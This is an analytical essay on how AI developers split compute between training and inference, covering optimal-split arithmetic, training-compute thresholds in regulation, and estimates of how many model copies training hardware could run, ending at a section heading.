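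*Sustainable AI* (2022), by Carole-Jean Wu and colleagues at Meta, reports that 10% of the power capacity of the company's AI hardware was for experiments, 20% for training and 70% for inference. The ratio of experiments and training to inference was therefore 0.4. Google's ratio is based on energy, so the two aren't directly comparable. A company has to build enough inference capacity for its busiest hour, and some of that capacity probably draws less power the rest of the time. Spending should follow capacity more closely than it follows energy use, since the owner pays for idle chips too. The paper also splits energy use, but only for a single recommendation model. Storing and preparing its data took 31%, experiments and training 29% and inference 40%, a ratio of 0.7.

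In 2021 the typical model at either company ranked posts, advertisements, videos or search results, so these figures don't describe chatbots, although people still quote them as if they did. A recommendation model does little computation for each prediction but makes an enormous number of predictions. It also goes out of date quickly, because people's interests and the items on offer keep changing. The company therefore retrains it all the time, and its training cost recurs, unlike the cost of a language model's final training run. Wu and colleagues found that the carbon footprint of Meta's recommendation models was split about evenly between training and inference, while inference made up 65% of the footprint of a language model the company used for translation.

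A fleet-wide ratio can also hide large changes in a small part of the fleet. Suppose nine tenths of a company's AI capacity runs recommendation and search, with Meta's 70% inference share, and the last tenth belongs to its language-model laboratory. If the laboratory uses five times as much capacity for inference as for training, the fleet's ratio of training to inference is 0.40. If it uses five times as much for training as for inference, the fleet's ratio is 0.55. A 25-fold change in the laboratory's own ratio therefore changes the fleet's ratio by a factor of only about 1.4.

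Cloud rental makes it even harder to split an operator's computing between its own training and inference. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) notes that a large portion of Google's computing power isn't available to Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, because Google rents it to other firms or uses it for something else. Anthropic, one of those firms, has committed to spending about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud. A split of Google's whole fleet today would therefore include some of Anthropic's training and inference as well as Google's own. SpaceX also rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, so its data centres are a poor guide to what its own AI division does.

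### Chips in use at five developers

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each laboratory had for its own use at the end of 2025, whether rented or owned, separately from the data-centre operators' total fleets. It gives the estimates below in H100-equivalents, converting other chips by comparing their peak speed on 8-bit numbers with the H100's. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as 2.3 H100s.

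| Developer | Middle estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Epoch AI modelled these figures from power capacity, spending and what it knows about large data centres, because developers rarely disclose which chips they have. It ran the uncertain inputs through a Monte Carlo simulation. The estimate for OpenAI has the firmest basis because OpenAI has published its power capacity, which was about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are wide because Epoch AI had to guess how each parent company divides its chips.

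Anthropic's filing came out after these estimates, so it can be used to check them. The company spent about $3.0 billion on compute and infrastructure in the last quarter of 2025, which is $1.14 per chip-hour if it had 1.19 million H100-equivalents for the whole quarter. The real price was higher, since Anthropic probably had fewer chips at the start of the quarter than at the end. The price still looks low compared with the $2 or more per hour that an H100 costs to rent, but Anthropic is a very large customer and relies heavily on Google's and Amazon's own chips, which may be cheaper for the same peak speed. The price would be $1.61 at the bottom of Epoch AI's range. The filing gives no strong reason to reject the middle estimate, though it perhaps favours the lower half of the range.

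The chip counts cover research, training and inference together, and Epoch AI doesn't divide them for each developer. Based on reported figures, it says OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between development and inference in 2025, and used a higher share for development in 2024 than in 2025. That is close to the spending ratio of 1.2 to 1.5 from OpenAI's accounts. There seems to be no public figure for calculating a comparable split for Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs or SpaceXAI.

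Knowing the size of a final run doesn't help much either. A run of 10^26 FLOP, Kaplan's limit for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, takes about 70 million H100-hours if the chips deliver 40% of their 16-bit peak. Anthropic's chips at the end of 2025 could have supplied that in two and a half days. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently and could make the run several times longer, but even ten runs of ten days each would occupy the chips for little more than a quarter of the year. The rest of the time, the chips could have been used for experiments or for serving customers, and the chip count would be the same either way.

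## Why training and inference spending tend to be of similar size

At OpenAI and Anthropic, development compute cost between one and two times as much as inference in 2025. A developer can, within limits, spend more on training to spend less on inference, or the reverse. If it picks the cheapest combination, neither cost should be many times larger than the other, as Ege Erdil argued in Epoch AI's article on dividing compute between the two. His argument covers one model's training run and that model's use, so it can't be applied directly to a company's yearly totals. The similar size of the two costs could also be a coincidence, since one depends on research plans and the other on how much people use the product.

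### How developers exchange one cost for the other

The most common way to use extra training compute to reduce inference compute is to train a smaller model on more text. For a fixed amount of training compute, a language model predicts text best if it is trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a rule of thumb from DeepMind's Chinchilla model of 2022. A smaller model needs more text than that to reach the same quality, so it takes more compute to train but less to process each token afterwards. Researchers call this overtraining. Pruning, which removes parameters that contribute little, and distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, also use extra compute before release to reduce the compute needed per token later.

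Other methods save on training and spend more on inference. A model can write out its reasoning before it answers, or search through many possible continuations, as Go programs do with moves. A user can also ask for several answers and keep the best. If each attempt has an independent chance p of being right, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem one time in ten has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. Ten attempts cost about as much as one attempt by a model with ten times the parameters, so if the larger model solves the problem only half the time, the smaller one has a better chance of solving it for the same money. But someone has to recognise the right answer, which is easy if a program can test it and hard for an essay. The average success rate can also mislead, because a model that always solves a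 tenth of the problems and never solves the rest gains nothing from repeated attempts.

In 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson estimated the limits of each method. Their ranges, which Epoch AI reproduces, predate reasoning models and are now mainly of historical interest.

| Method | Largest change in training compute | Largest change in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, more data | 16-fold | 5-fold |
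| Tree search | 40-fold | 40-fold |
| Pruning | about 10-fold | about 10-fold |
| Repeated sampling, answers cheap to check | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |
| Repeated sampling, answers costly to check | 10-fold | 28-fold |

"Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference" estimates, as a rule of thumb, that each method it covers saves about a factor of ten in either training or inference compute, in exchange for somewhat more than a factor of ten in the other. It gives no estimate for written-out reasoning, which has since become the most important of these methods.

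Developers can also combine smaller, longer-trained models with repeated sampling. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked whether planning to sample a model repeatedly should change which model a developer trains. They fitted formulas to 106 models and gave every model the same inference budget, so a model half the size got twice as many attempts. The best choice was a much smaller model trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. They then trained such models, which outperformed models of the usual proportions. But all their models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were simple. They also fixed the training and inference budgets separately, so their result helps a developer choose a model for given budgets but doesn't show how large each budget should be.

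### The cheapest split

Suppose a developer can multiply training compute by 10^β, divide inference compute by 10^α, and get the same performance. Let T be the compute for training the model and I the compute for all its inference over its time in service. If the developer moves a distance t along this exchange, its total becomes

total = T × 10^(βt) + I × 10^(−αt).

If T and I are already the cheapest split, a small move in either direction saves nothing, so the slope of the total is zero at t = 0. Leaving out a constant factor, this means

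βT − αI = 0.

Therefore T ÷ I = α ÷ β, and training's share of the total is

T ÷ (T + I) = α ÷ (α + β).

If spending ten times as much on training cuts the inference spending needed for the same performance to a tenth, total spending is lowest when the two are equal. Moving away from an equal split in either direction raises the total.

Epoch AI's example starts with 1 zettaFLOP (10^21 FLOP) of training and 100 of inference. The developer can use ten times as much compute for training to cut inference compute to a tenth. Training and inference then take 10 zettaFLOP each, and the total falls from 101 to 20. If the developer repeats the step, it uses 100 for training and 1 for inference, and the total rises back to 101.

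The saving is large because the example starts so far from an even split. The saving is much smaller when the starting split is closer to the minimum, as this table shows for a one-for-one exchange.

| Larger cost ÷ smaller cost | Total cost above the minimum |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6% |
| 4 | 25% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 100 | 405% |

A developer therefore has a strong reason to avoid a ratio of 100 but only a weak reason to avoid a ratio of 2. The result also doesn't depend much on the exact exchange rate between training and inference. The 2023 ranges differ widely between methods, but the formula gives training a share of 37% for overtraining, 67% for repeated sampling with cheap checks, and between 37% and 67% for the other methods.

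*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a fellowship project with the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a newer exchange rate. Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by training compute and looked up how many tokens the best models in each group needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. By this estimate, cutting training compute by one order of magnitude requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference. With β = 1 and α = 1.4, the cheapest split is 58% for training and 42% for inference.

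The underlying token counts suggest a lower figure. Models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, and those trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. That is a factor of 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, which gives training a 54% share.

A bigger problem with counting tokens is that a smaller model does less arithmetic for each one. If developers increase parameters and data together, a model trained with a tenth of the compute has about a third of the parameters. Fourteen times as many tokens then take only 4.5 times as much compute, and training's share drops to 40%. The correction is smaller for some pairs of models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b but has only 1.4 times as many active parameters, so the cheapest split between training and inference would be about even.

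The exchange rate also varies by task. On the scientific programming test SciCode, gpt-oss-120b gained about five times as much per additional token as gpt-oss-20b, but on the agent test tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that no single exponent or balance holds everywhere. Training's share of spending could be 40% or 60% for a particular product, but these estimates give no reason to expect 5% or 95%.

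### Demand, prices and limits

A developer has to choose the size of a training run before it knows how much people will use the model. If it plans to spend equally on training and inference, training will be 20% of the total if use is four times the forecast, and 80% if use is a quarter of the forecast. A single model's ratio can therefore be far from 1 even if the developer planned well.

Inference also happens later than training, when computing is cheaper. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Cheaper future compute shifts more of the total FLOP to inference, as Erdil expected, but the split of spending should stay the same if the developer foresees the lower price. With a constant exchange rate, 1% more training always saves the same percentage of inference, so the developer only has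 to compare spending on the two. If the price of inference halves, the developer benefits from training less and running the model more until spending returns to the same proportion. Low utilisation in inference has the same effect as a high price. The formula is therefore more useful for predicting spending than for predicting FLOP.

The trade-off between training and inference spending can also reach a limit. In every release period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores stopped rising after a certain number of tokens. Overtraining probably has a limit too, but researchers disagree about where it is. Harm de Vries put the smallest practical size at about 30% of what the Chinchilla rule recommends, while Nikhil Sardana and colleagues trained models on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter without reaching a limit. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that developers' models are shrinking by about 40%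 a year relative to the recommended size. If inference still costs more than training after a developer has used up every way of making it cheaper, the ratio stays below one.

### One model or the whole research budget

The argument requires comparing a final training run with the inference it supports, and the ratio it predicts for them is too high. The exchange rates above imply that training should cost between 0.7 and 1.4 times as much as inference, depending on the correction for model size. In 2025, OpenAI's final runs cost about 0.1 times as much as its inference. The ratio is close to one only if training cost includes all development compute.

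The fictional company Harrow also has a ratio of 0.1, spending $60 million on the final run and $600 million on lifetime inference. At a one-for-one exchange, it could spend about $190 million on each and save $280 million. A real developer would be unlikely to ignore that saving, so either the exchange isn't available or a larger run has drawbacks beyond the cost of its chip-hours, such as delay. OpenAI appears to have released GPT-5 as a smaller model partly because it was in a hurry.

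Experiments may be another reason the final training run costs less than inference. Suppose each dollar spent on the final run requires nine dollars of experiments, and a larger run requires proportionally larger experiments. Each dollar of final training then costs the developer ten dollars in total. Since the cheapest split between development and inference spending doesn't depend on prices, total development spending should about equal inference spending, and the final run should cost about a tenth as much. OpenAI's spending was close to this. But its development spending rose in 2025 while its flagship probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, so experiments and final runs don't always grow together. The calculation also ignores the benefit of some experiments to later models.

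Dario Amodei gave a different explanation, which applies directly to research budgets, on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He said returns to research compute are roughly logarithmic, so each additional dollar is worth less than the last. A company that did no research would fall behind and lose its customers, but spending everything on research would leave it with no revenue. Research therefore gets a substantial share, rather than 5% or 95%. Amodei used 50% only as a round number, and diminishing returns don't imply that figure.

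He also said that a company only partly chooses the split, because it has to buy computing capacity before it knows the demand. If demand is higher than expected, the company serves customers with chips meant for research. If demand is lower, the spare chips go to research and the company loses money. A ratio close to one may therefore show that a company forecast demand well.

High profit margins could raise the ratio of training to inference spending. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis suggested on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a developer might spend $10 on inference capacity, earn $50 from it and put the $40 profit into training. It would then spend four times as much on training as on inference. That is an upper limit, because companies also have to pay for staff and other expenses, but competition to have the best model gives them a reason to move towards it.

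### Inference inside the training budget

Reinforcement learning includes both training and inference, which the comparison so far treats as separate. The chip designer Reiner Pope estimated on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2026 that it takes between 2 and 6 FLOP per active parameter for each generated token. The low end applies if the developer trains on almost none of the answers it generates, and the high end if it trains on all of them.

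Pope guessed that developers split their compute about equally among pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference, because the sum of two quantities is often smallest where they are equal if one falls as the other rises. He conceded that an even split between all training and inference would be just as defensible. He used his guess to estimate how far developers overtrain their models. He assumed that a frontier model has 100 billion active parameters and serves about 200 trillion tokens in two months. If the developer also pre-trains it on roughly that many tokens, it uses about 100 times the 2 trillion that the Chinchilla rule recommends. This calculation assumes an equal split, so it isn't evidence for one.

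Spending on reinforcement learning has grown quickly. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis described it as generally small compared with spending on pre-training. A month later, xAI released Grok 4, which reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, according to *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI. Reflection's figures for Beam show that about four fifths of the chips in its main reinforcement-learning campaign only generated attempts, which is inference. From these figures, inference took an estimated 55% to 58% of all chip-hours in that campaign and pre-training combined.

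The share of development compute that goes to inference varies a lot between developers. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, says that 85% of the compute for its Composer 2.5 model went into additional training and reinforcement learning on top of another developer's open model. Some of that was ordinary training, so inference took less than 85%. In the development of Olmo 3, a family of open models, reinforcement learning took only 3.8% of chip-hours, but generating synthetic data, which is also inference, took 36.9%.

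Inference may have taken up about half of OpenAI's development compute in 2025. The leaked Azure documents imply about $5.7 billion more inference spending than OpenAI seems to assign to customers in its accounts. If all the extra inference was for research, it made up 43% to 54% of development compute, and development still cost 1.2 to 1.5 times as much as serving customers. But if research inference is counted with customer inference instead of with development, the spending left for training was only 0.3 to 0.5 times the spending on all inference. Investors need the first ratio because it separates the cost of making models from the cost of serving them, while people deciding which chips to build need the second. Both ratios depend on leaked figures that may overstate what OpenAI paid.

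A developer's own research agents make it harder to separate training costs from inference costs. An agent that writes code for the company's researchers runs on the same kind of server as one that writes code for a customer, but its cost counts as research and development. There seems to be no public figure for how much compute such agents use.

Using inference during training can reduce the inference needed later. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. Its network guided a search through possible moves, and the program played much better with this search than the network did alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the results of the search, and repeated the process many times. Eventually the network played at a professional level without search, with a rating of 3,055. Adding search still raised the rating to 5,185. A language-model developer could similarly train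 a model to directly give answers that it used to reach by long reasoning. Ord thinks it is unclear how far this would go.

Most reinforcement learning of language models doesn't seem to fit the argument that the two costs should be similar. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) discusses another essay by Ord, in which he argues that reinforcement learning mainly enables models to make good use of longer answers. The developer must then pay for more inference to benefit from the extra training, so the two costs rise together. From charts that OpenAI published for its o1 model, Ord estimated that matching the effect of 100 times more inference takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Using that estimate in the formula, reinforcement learning would get half as much compute as inference.

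Epoch AI agrees that the gains come largely with longer answers, but doubts the 10,000 figure because OpenAI's charts had few points and no numbers on their horizontal axes, and because training methods have probably improved since. Epoch AI also expects the extra inference cost to be temporary, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. For example, scoring about 27% on the mathematics test FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens in April 2025. That December, a newer model reached the same score with 5 million tokens, at about a third of the cost.

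### Train once, deploy many

Epoch AI combines the fact that one training run can serve any number of copies with the exchange between training and inference, and argues that AI has increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling all the compute more than doubles the output. If twice as many copies produce twice as much, and the exchange rate c = α ÷ β is constant, then

output ∝ I × T^c.

Epoch AI's example sets c to 1 and compares four models.

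| Model | Training, FLOP | Inference, FLOP | Total, FLOP | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 1 |
| B | 1 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | 2 |
| C | 2 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | 2 |
| D | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 4 |

Model B is the same model as A with twice as many copies. Model C is better trained and produces twice as much as A with the same inference compute. Model D has both advantages and produces four times as much as A with twice the total compute. For other exchange rates c, doubling total compute multiplies output by 2^(1 + c), which is 5.3 for Ruiloba Portilla's rate of 1.4 and 3.2 for the lowest of the corrected rates. For a fixed total, output is again highest when training gets α ÷ (α + β) of the compute.

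Unlike a trained AI model, a trained person can't be copied, so each new worker needs separate training. A larger human economy can still get more than proportional returns, because it has more researchers and their discoveries benefit everyone.

The gain can be less than fourfold, because more output would lower prices, which Epoch AI leaves out, and some work can't be divided among twice as many copies. Training and inference can also typically be traded off over only a few orders of magnitude. This limit doesn't rule out increasing returns, because a developer that always doubles both keeps their ratio the same. But more training eventually stops improving performance on a given task, and output then grows only as fast as the number of copies.

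Epoch AI also applies the formula to an imaginary economy in which AI makes the chips it runs on and chips never wear out. More chips allow more training, which makes every chip more productive, so growth keeps accelerating. With c = 1, the growth rate doubles each time training compute doubles. Epoch AI calls this a toy model, and it depends on the exchange rate staying the same through many doublings.

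### Rules based on training compute

Several laws use training compute to identify powerful models. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 sets one of 10^26. Such rules work best if a model's abilities depend mainly on its training, but inference scaling makes them depend less on it. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that performs like one trained with 10^27 when it uses 10,000 times more inference compute. That much inference would be too expensive for most uses, but someone with a few important tasks might pay for it.

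Ruiloba Portilla's exchange rate is almost the same as Ord's. Making up for a 1,000-fold reduction in training compute would take about 16,000 times as much inference compute (4.2 orders of magnitude). Ruiloba Portilla and Ord differ mainly on whether the exchange extends that far. Ruiloba Portilla finds that scores level off well before models make up such a large gap, and that models with more training compute do better at any given number of tokens. On this view, training compute thresholds remain useful, though they should allow for what inference can add. MIRI's own proposal for an international agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Ord acknowledges the plateaus but expects developers to keep raising them. OpenAI's o3 could already use 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini.

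Neither author wants to abandon the thresholds. Ord suggests adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models whose post-training prepares them to use a lot of inference. Regulators could also test what a model can do with a lot of inference compute. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act already requires developers to take inference compute into account. A lower threshold would be harder to administer, and testing requires regulators to decide how much inference a determined user might buy.

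Inference used during training counts towards the EU threshold, but on Ord's reading the law requires oversight only once a developer puts the model on the EU market. A company could therefore improve a model greatly and use it internally without outsiders knowing, which is one reason to regulate the largest developers as companies instead of regulating each model. Epoch AI adds that compute relates to ability differently in reasoning training than in pre-training, so two models with the same total FLOP can differ widely in what they can do. According to Kaplan's figures, some of Anthropic's frontier models of 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so a threshold at that level, applied to each model separately, would miss them.

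## How many copies the training hardware could run

Once a training run ends, the developer can use the same chips to run copies of the finished model. Well-known estimates range from 300,000 copies of GPT-4 to several hundred million copies of a future system. Most of the difference comes from how many chips the estimate counts, how much text the model was trained on, and how fast a copy has to work.

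### The calculation

The training FLOP divided by the length of the run in seconds gives the FLOP per second that the chips delivered. Dividing that by the FLOP for one token of inference gives tokens per second, and dividing again by the speed of one copy gives the number of copies:

copies = training FLOP ÷ training seconds ÷ FLOP per token ÷ tokens per second per copy.

Substituting the rules of 6 and 2 FLOP per active parameter cancels the active parameters, as in the break-even rule, and leaves a factor of three. Chips may also run at a different utilisation in inference, so the full formula is

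copies ≈ 3 × training tokens ÷ (training seconds × tokens per second per copy) × (inference utilisation ÷ training utilisation).

In other words, the chips can process three times as many tokens per second in inference as they did in training, before the utilisation correction. Suppose a developer trains a model on 13 trillion tokens in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and each copy works at 10 tokens a second. Then

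3 × 13 trillion ÷ (8.64 million × 10) ≈ 450,000 copies.

If utilisation in inference is half what it was in training, the number drops to about 225,000.

Model size cancels out of the formula only because the length of the training run is an input. On the same chips, a model with twice the active parameters takes twice as long to train on the same text, and the chips can run half as many copies of it. The formula is still useful for closed models, because an outsider who knows the number of training tokens and the training dates doesn't need the parameter count.

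The tokens and the days must cover the same stage of training. Harrow, the fictional company, pre-trained its model on 20 trillion tokens in about six weeks, and post-training took another six. Using the first six weeks, the formula gives 330,000 copies at 50 tokens a second, or 170,000 after correcting for Harrow's lower utilisation in inference. The corrected figure matches the earlier one of nearly 17 copies on each of 10,000 chips. Someone who knew only the twelve-week total would calculate half as many copies.

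The speed of a copy is the hardest input to justify, because it depends on what the copy is supposed to replace. A 2024 LessWrong essay, written for a BlueDot Impact course, compares several human speeds. People type about 52 words a minute, or 1.16 tokens a second, and read about 238 words a minute, or 5.28 tokens a second. The essay's highest benchmark is 10 words a second, or 13.33 tokens, a generous allowance for everything a person writes, says and thinks. Using the lowest speed instead of the highest gives more than eleven times as many copies.

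### Four well-known estimates

| Estimate | Number | Hardware counted | What one copy needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 300,000 copies of GPT-4 | One training run's | 10 tokens a second |
| Karnofsky | About 300 million copies for a year | One training run's total FLOP | 10^14 FLOP per second |
| Aschenbrenner | 100 million human-equivalents | Half of a 2027 inference fleet | 1.7 tokens a second |
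| Amodei | "Millions of instances" | One training run's, around 2027 | 10 to 100 times human speed |

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated in a 2023 interview (Future of Life Institute, *Tom Davidson on How Quickly AI Could Automate the Economy*) that the hardware used to train GPT-4 could run 300,000 copies of it at 10 tokens a second each. He started from 3 × 10^25 FLOP of training over 115 days, which is 3 × 10^18 FLOP per second. Assuming 20 training tokens per parameter, he estimated that GPT-4 had about 500 billion parameters and therefore needed 10^12 FLOP to generate each token. The hardware could then produce 3 million tokens a second across all copies.

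Davidson's parameter count implies 10 trillion training tokens. Putting that figure and the 115 days into the short formula also gives 300,000 copies. An error in the tokens, the days or the speed would change this result, but an error in the parameter count alone would not. Davidson gave the speed as 10 words a second but calculated with 10 tokens a second. At 10 words a second, the result is about 225,000 copies.

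The LessWrong essay repeats this calculation with a misprint. It correctly reports that Davidson used 3 × 10^25 FLOP, but the division it prints starts from 2 × 10^25, which would give 2 × 10^18 FLOP per second and 200,000 copies. It also gives the training rule as 2 × parameters × tokens, which comes to 10^25 FLOP for 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens. Davidson's figure requires the usual factor of 6. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Redoing every step from that estimate gives about 250,000 copies rather than 200,000, because a smaller training run also implies a smaller model, which takes less compute to run.

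Holden Karnofsky reached a number a thousand times larger in his Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He used Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which bases its estimate of the computation a human-level system would need partly on the human brain. He assumed such a system would take 10^30 FLOP to train and 10^14 FLOP per second to run. The computation used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year each, or more than a billion at once for 100 days.

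This result depends mainly on the small amount of compute assumed for running each copy, 10^14 FLOP per second. At 10 tokens a second, that would be enough for a language model with 5 trillion active parameters. To use up 10^30 FLOP, the developer would have to train that model on about 33,000 trillion tokens, more than 700 times as many as DeepSeek used for V4.1 Flash. At 20 training tokens per parameter, the same training compute would produce a much larger model, and the total would be about 17 million copy-years. Karnofsky wasn't describing a language model, so this isn't a mistake, but his number doesn't apply to language models. He also assumes about a tenth of the running compute in Cotra's central estimate. He chose inputs to fit an early arrival, around 2036, and says her central assumptions for both training and running would give even more copies.

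Karnofsky's calculation uses the same amount of computing twice, first to train the model and then to run the copies. A developer that rents its chips has to pay for both, and it may have spent all its money on training. The usual answer is that investors who funded the project when it was speculative would probably provide the same amount again once it had worked.

In section II of *Situational Awareness*, "From AGI to Superintelligence", former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated how many human-equivalents a leading developer's whole inference fleet could run. He assumed the developer would have tens of millions of A100-equivalents by 2027, at $1 per chip-hour. GPT-4 Turbo cost $0.03 per thousand tokens, so a dollar bought 33,000 tokens, and he put the fleet's output at about a trillion tokens an hour. He estimated that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour.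 That gave him roughly 200 million human-equivalents, or 100 million with half the chips set aside for experiments.

A trillion tokens an hour requires 30 million chips. Without rounding, Aschenbrenner's final figure is 83 million rather than 100 million. The training cluster alone, which he put at 10 million A100-equivalents or more, would support 28 million on the same assumptions. At Davidson's speed of 10 tokens a second, the whole fleet would support 14 million. Aschenbrenner's estimate depends heavily on assuming a large fleet and a human who produces few tokens per second. It also assumes that tokens from a far more capable model cost no more than GPT-4 Turbo's. He defended this by noting that GPT-4's price had fallen below GPT-3's release price.

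His assumption about the fleet has held up fairly well. Thirty million A100s do about as much arithmetic as 10 million H100s, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. If that number triples every year, as OpenAI's power capacity did in 2024 and 2025, it will pass 10 million during 2027.

Aschenbrenner also calculated how many copies could run at a higher speed. He used Jacob Steinhardt's rule that an operator can replace 125 copies with one that is 25 times as fast. Starting from copies at 5 times human speed, he arrived at about 1 million copies at 100 times human speed. This seems to count the initial speed twice. If each copy already works 5 times as fast as a person, 100 million human-equivalents are 20 million copies, and replacing every 125 with one faster copy leaves about 160,000.

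Dario Amodei's estimate is the best known and the hardest to check, because he gives no calculation. *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats a definition of powerful AI from his earlier essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which the resources used to train the model can run "millions of instances of it". He says this matches projected cluster sizes by about 2027. The 50 million "geniuses" he later asks the reader to imagine are part of a thought experiment.

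*Machines of Loving Grace* says that AI systems could write a page in perhaps 20 seconds, which is about 33 tokens a second for a 500-word page. To run a million copies at that speed on its training hardware, a developer would need to have trained on about 96 trillion tokens in 100 days, or 32 trillion in 33 days. DeepSeek trained V4 on a little over 32 trillion tokens, so a developer that completed a similar run in about 33 days could run a million copies. Running several million would require a larger or faster training run than any with published figures.

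### Five methods in one essay

The LessWrong essay estimates how many copies of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) could run at once. It defines AGI as an AI that can do nearly anything a human professional can. Most of its methods spread the compute of a projected training run over an assumed 100 days, then divide the resulting FLOP per second by the FLOP per second one AGI needs. The projected training run for 2030 uses 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP, about 9,000 times GPT-4's training compute.

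| Method | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio, from GPT-3 | Training FLOP is always 900 billion times the FLOP per token | 7,800 to 90,000, in any year |
| Fixed ratio, from GPT-4 | The same, with GPT-4's ratio | 52,000 to 5.9 million, in any year |
| Flat cost | A token never takes more computation than GPT-4's | 6.1 billion in 2030 |
| Human brain | One AGI needs 10^15 FLOP per second | 22 million in 2030 |
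| Chips | 102 million H100-equivalents run a model 100 times GPT-4's size | 20 to 225 million in 2030 |
| Ability per token | An AGI needs 10 to 100,000 times as many tokens as a person | The results above, divided by that number |

The fixed-ratio method gives the same population for a run of any size, which the essay describes as curious. This happens because the size of the run cancels out. Training FLOP divided by FLOP per token is three times the number of training tokens, so a fixed ratio means a fixed amount of text. GPT-3's ratio of 900 billion corresponds to 300 billion tokens, about a hundredth of what developers use now. For GPT-4, the essay prints ratios of 59.7 billion and 597 billion, depending on whether all the parameters are active or a tenth of them. But its own inputs give 6 trillion and 60 trillion, and the populations it lists fit these larger ratios. The essay favors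 this method least, which is the right judgment at least when the method uses GPT-3's ratio.

The flat-cost method starts from an outside estimate of ChatGPT's traffic, doubles the number of users to allow for growth, and gets 9 million tokens a second. That is equivalent to 675,000 copies of GPT-4, each running at 13.33 tokens a second. The method then increases the number of copies in proportion to training compute, which gives 6.1 billion copies in 2030. But if training compute grows 9,000-fold and the FLOP per token stays the same, the number of training tokens must also grow 9,000-fold. Developers are unlikely to find that much useful text, so the 6.1 billion figure is the least believable of the essay's results.

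The brain method is the same as Karnofsky's but uses different numbers. Joe Carlsmith, who studied the question for Open Philanthropy, thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to match the brain, given the right software. One commenter on the essay preferred 10^14, which would raise the 2030 figure to 220 million. Another, who had researched the question separately, also arrived at a number near 10^15. Neither number is an estimate of the compute an AGI built from language models would need.

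The chips method multiplies an estimate of GPT-4's output on one H100, 256 tokens a second, by the number of chips, and divides by 100 for the larger model. It gives 20 million copies, and allowing for better use of memory bandwidth raises the range to between 65 million and 750 million. The chip count looks too high, because Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* associates about 100 million H100-equivalents with a run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP, nearly five times the run the essay uses for the same year. Even so, 20 million is close to the 34 million copies that the copies formula gives for 100 times the worked example's 13 trillion tokens, over 100 days at 13.33 tokens a second per copy.

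All these results assume that a token from an AGI is worth as much as a token of human thought. The last method drops that assumption. If an AGI needs 10,000 times as many tokens as a person for the same work, the AGI population in 2030 falls to 4,950 by the chips method and to 13 by one version of the fixed-ratio method. The essay's equation inverts the correction, so that a less capable model would yield a larger population, but the table applies it correctly. A commenter expected the first transformative systems to need every available trick and a great deal of inference, which would mean few copies. Another replied that such a system would probably find ways to make itself more efficient within days.

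The authors averaged every estimate from the first four methods and got 2.8 billion, or 61 million without the ten highest and ten lowest. They then suggested multiplying by 24, because AIs don't sleep, several projects might succeed and a developer could stop training. The averages don't mean much, because they mix forecasts for different years and weight each method by the number of rows in its table. Their wide range, from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions, better describes what the methods support.

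### More hardware than one run, or less

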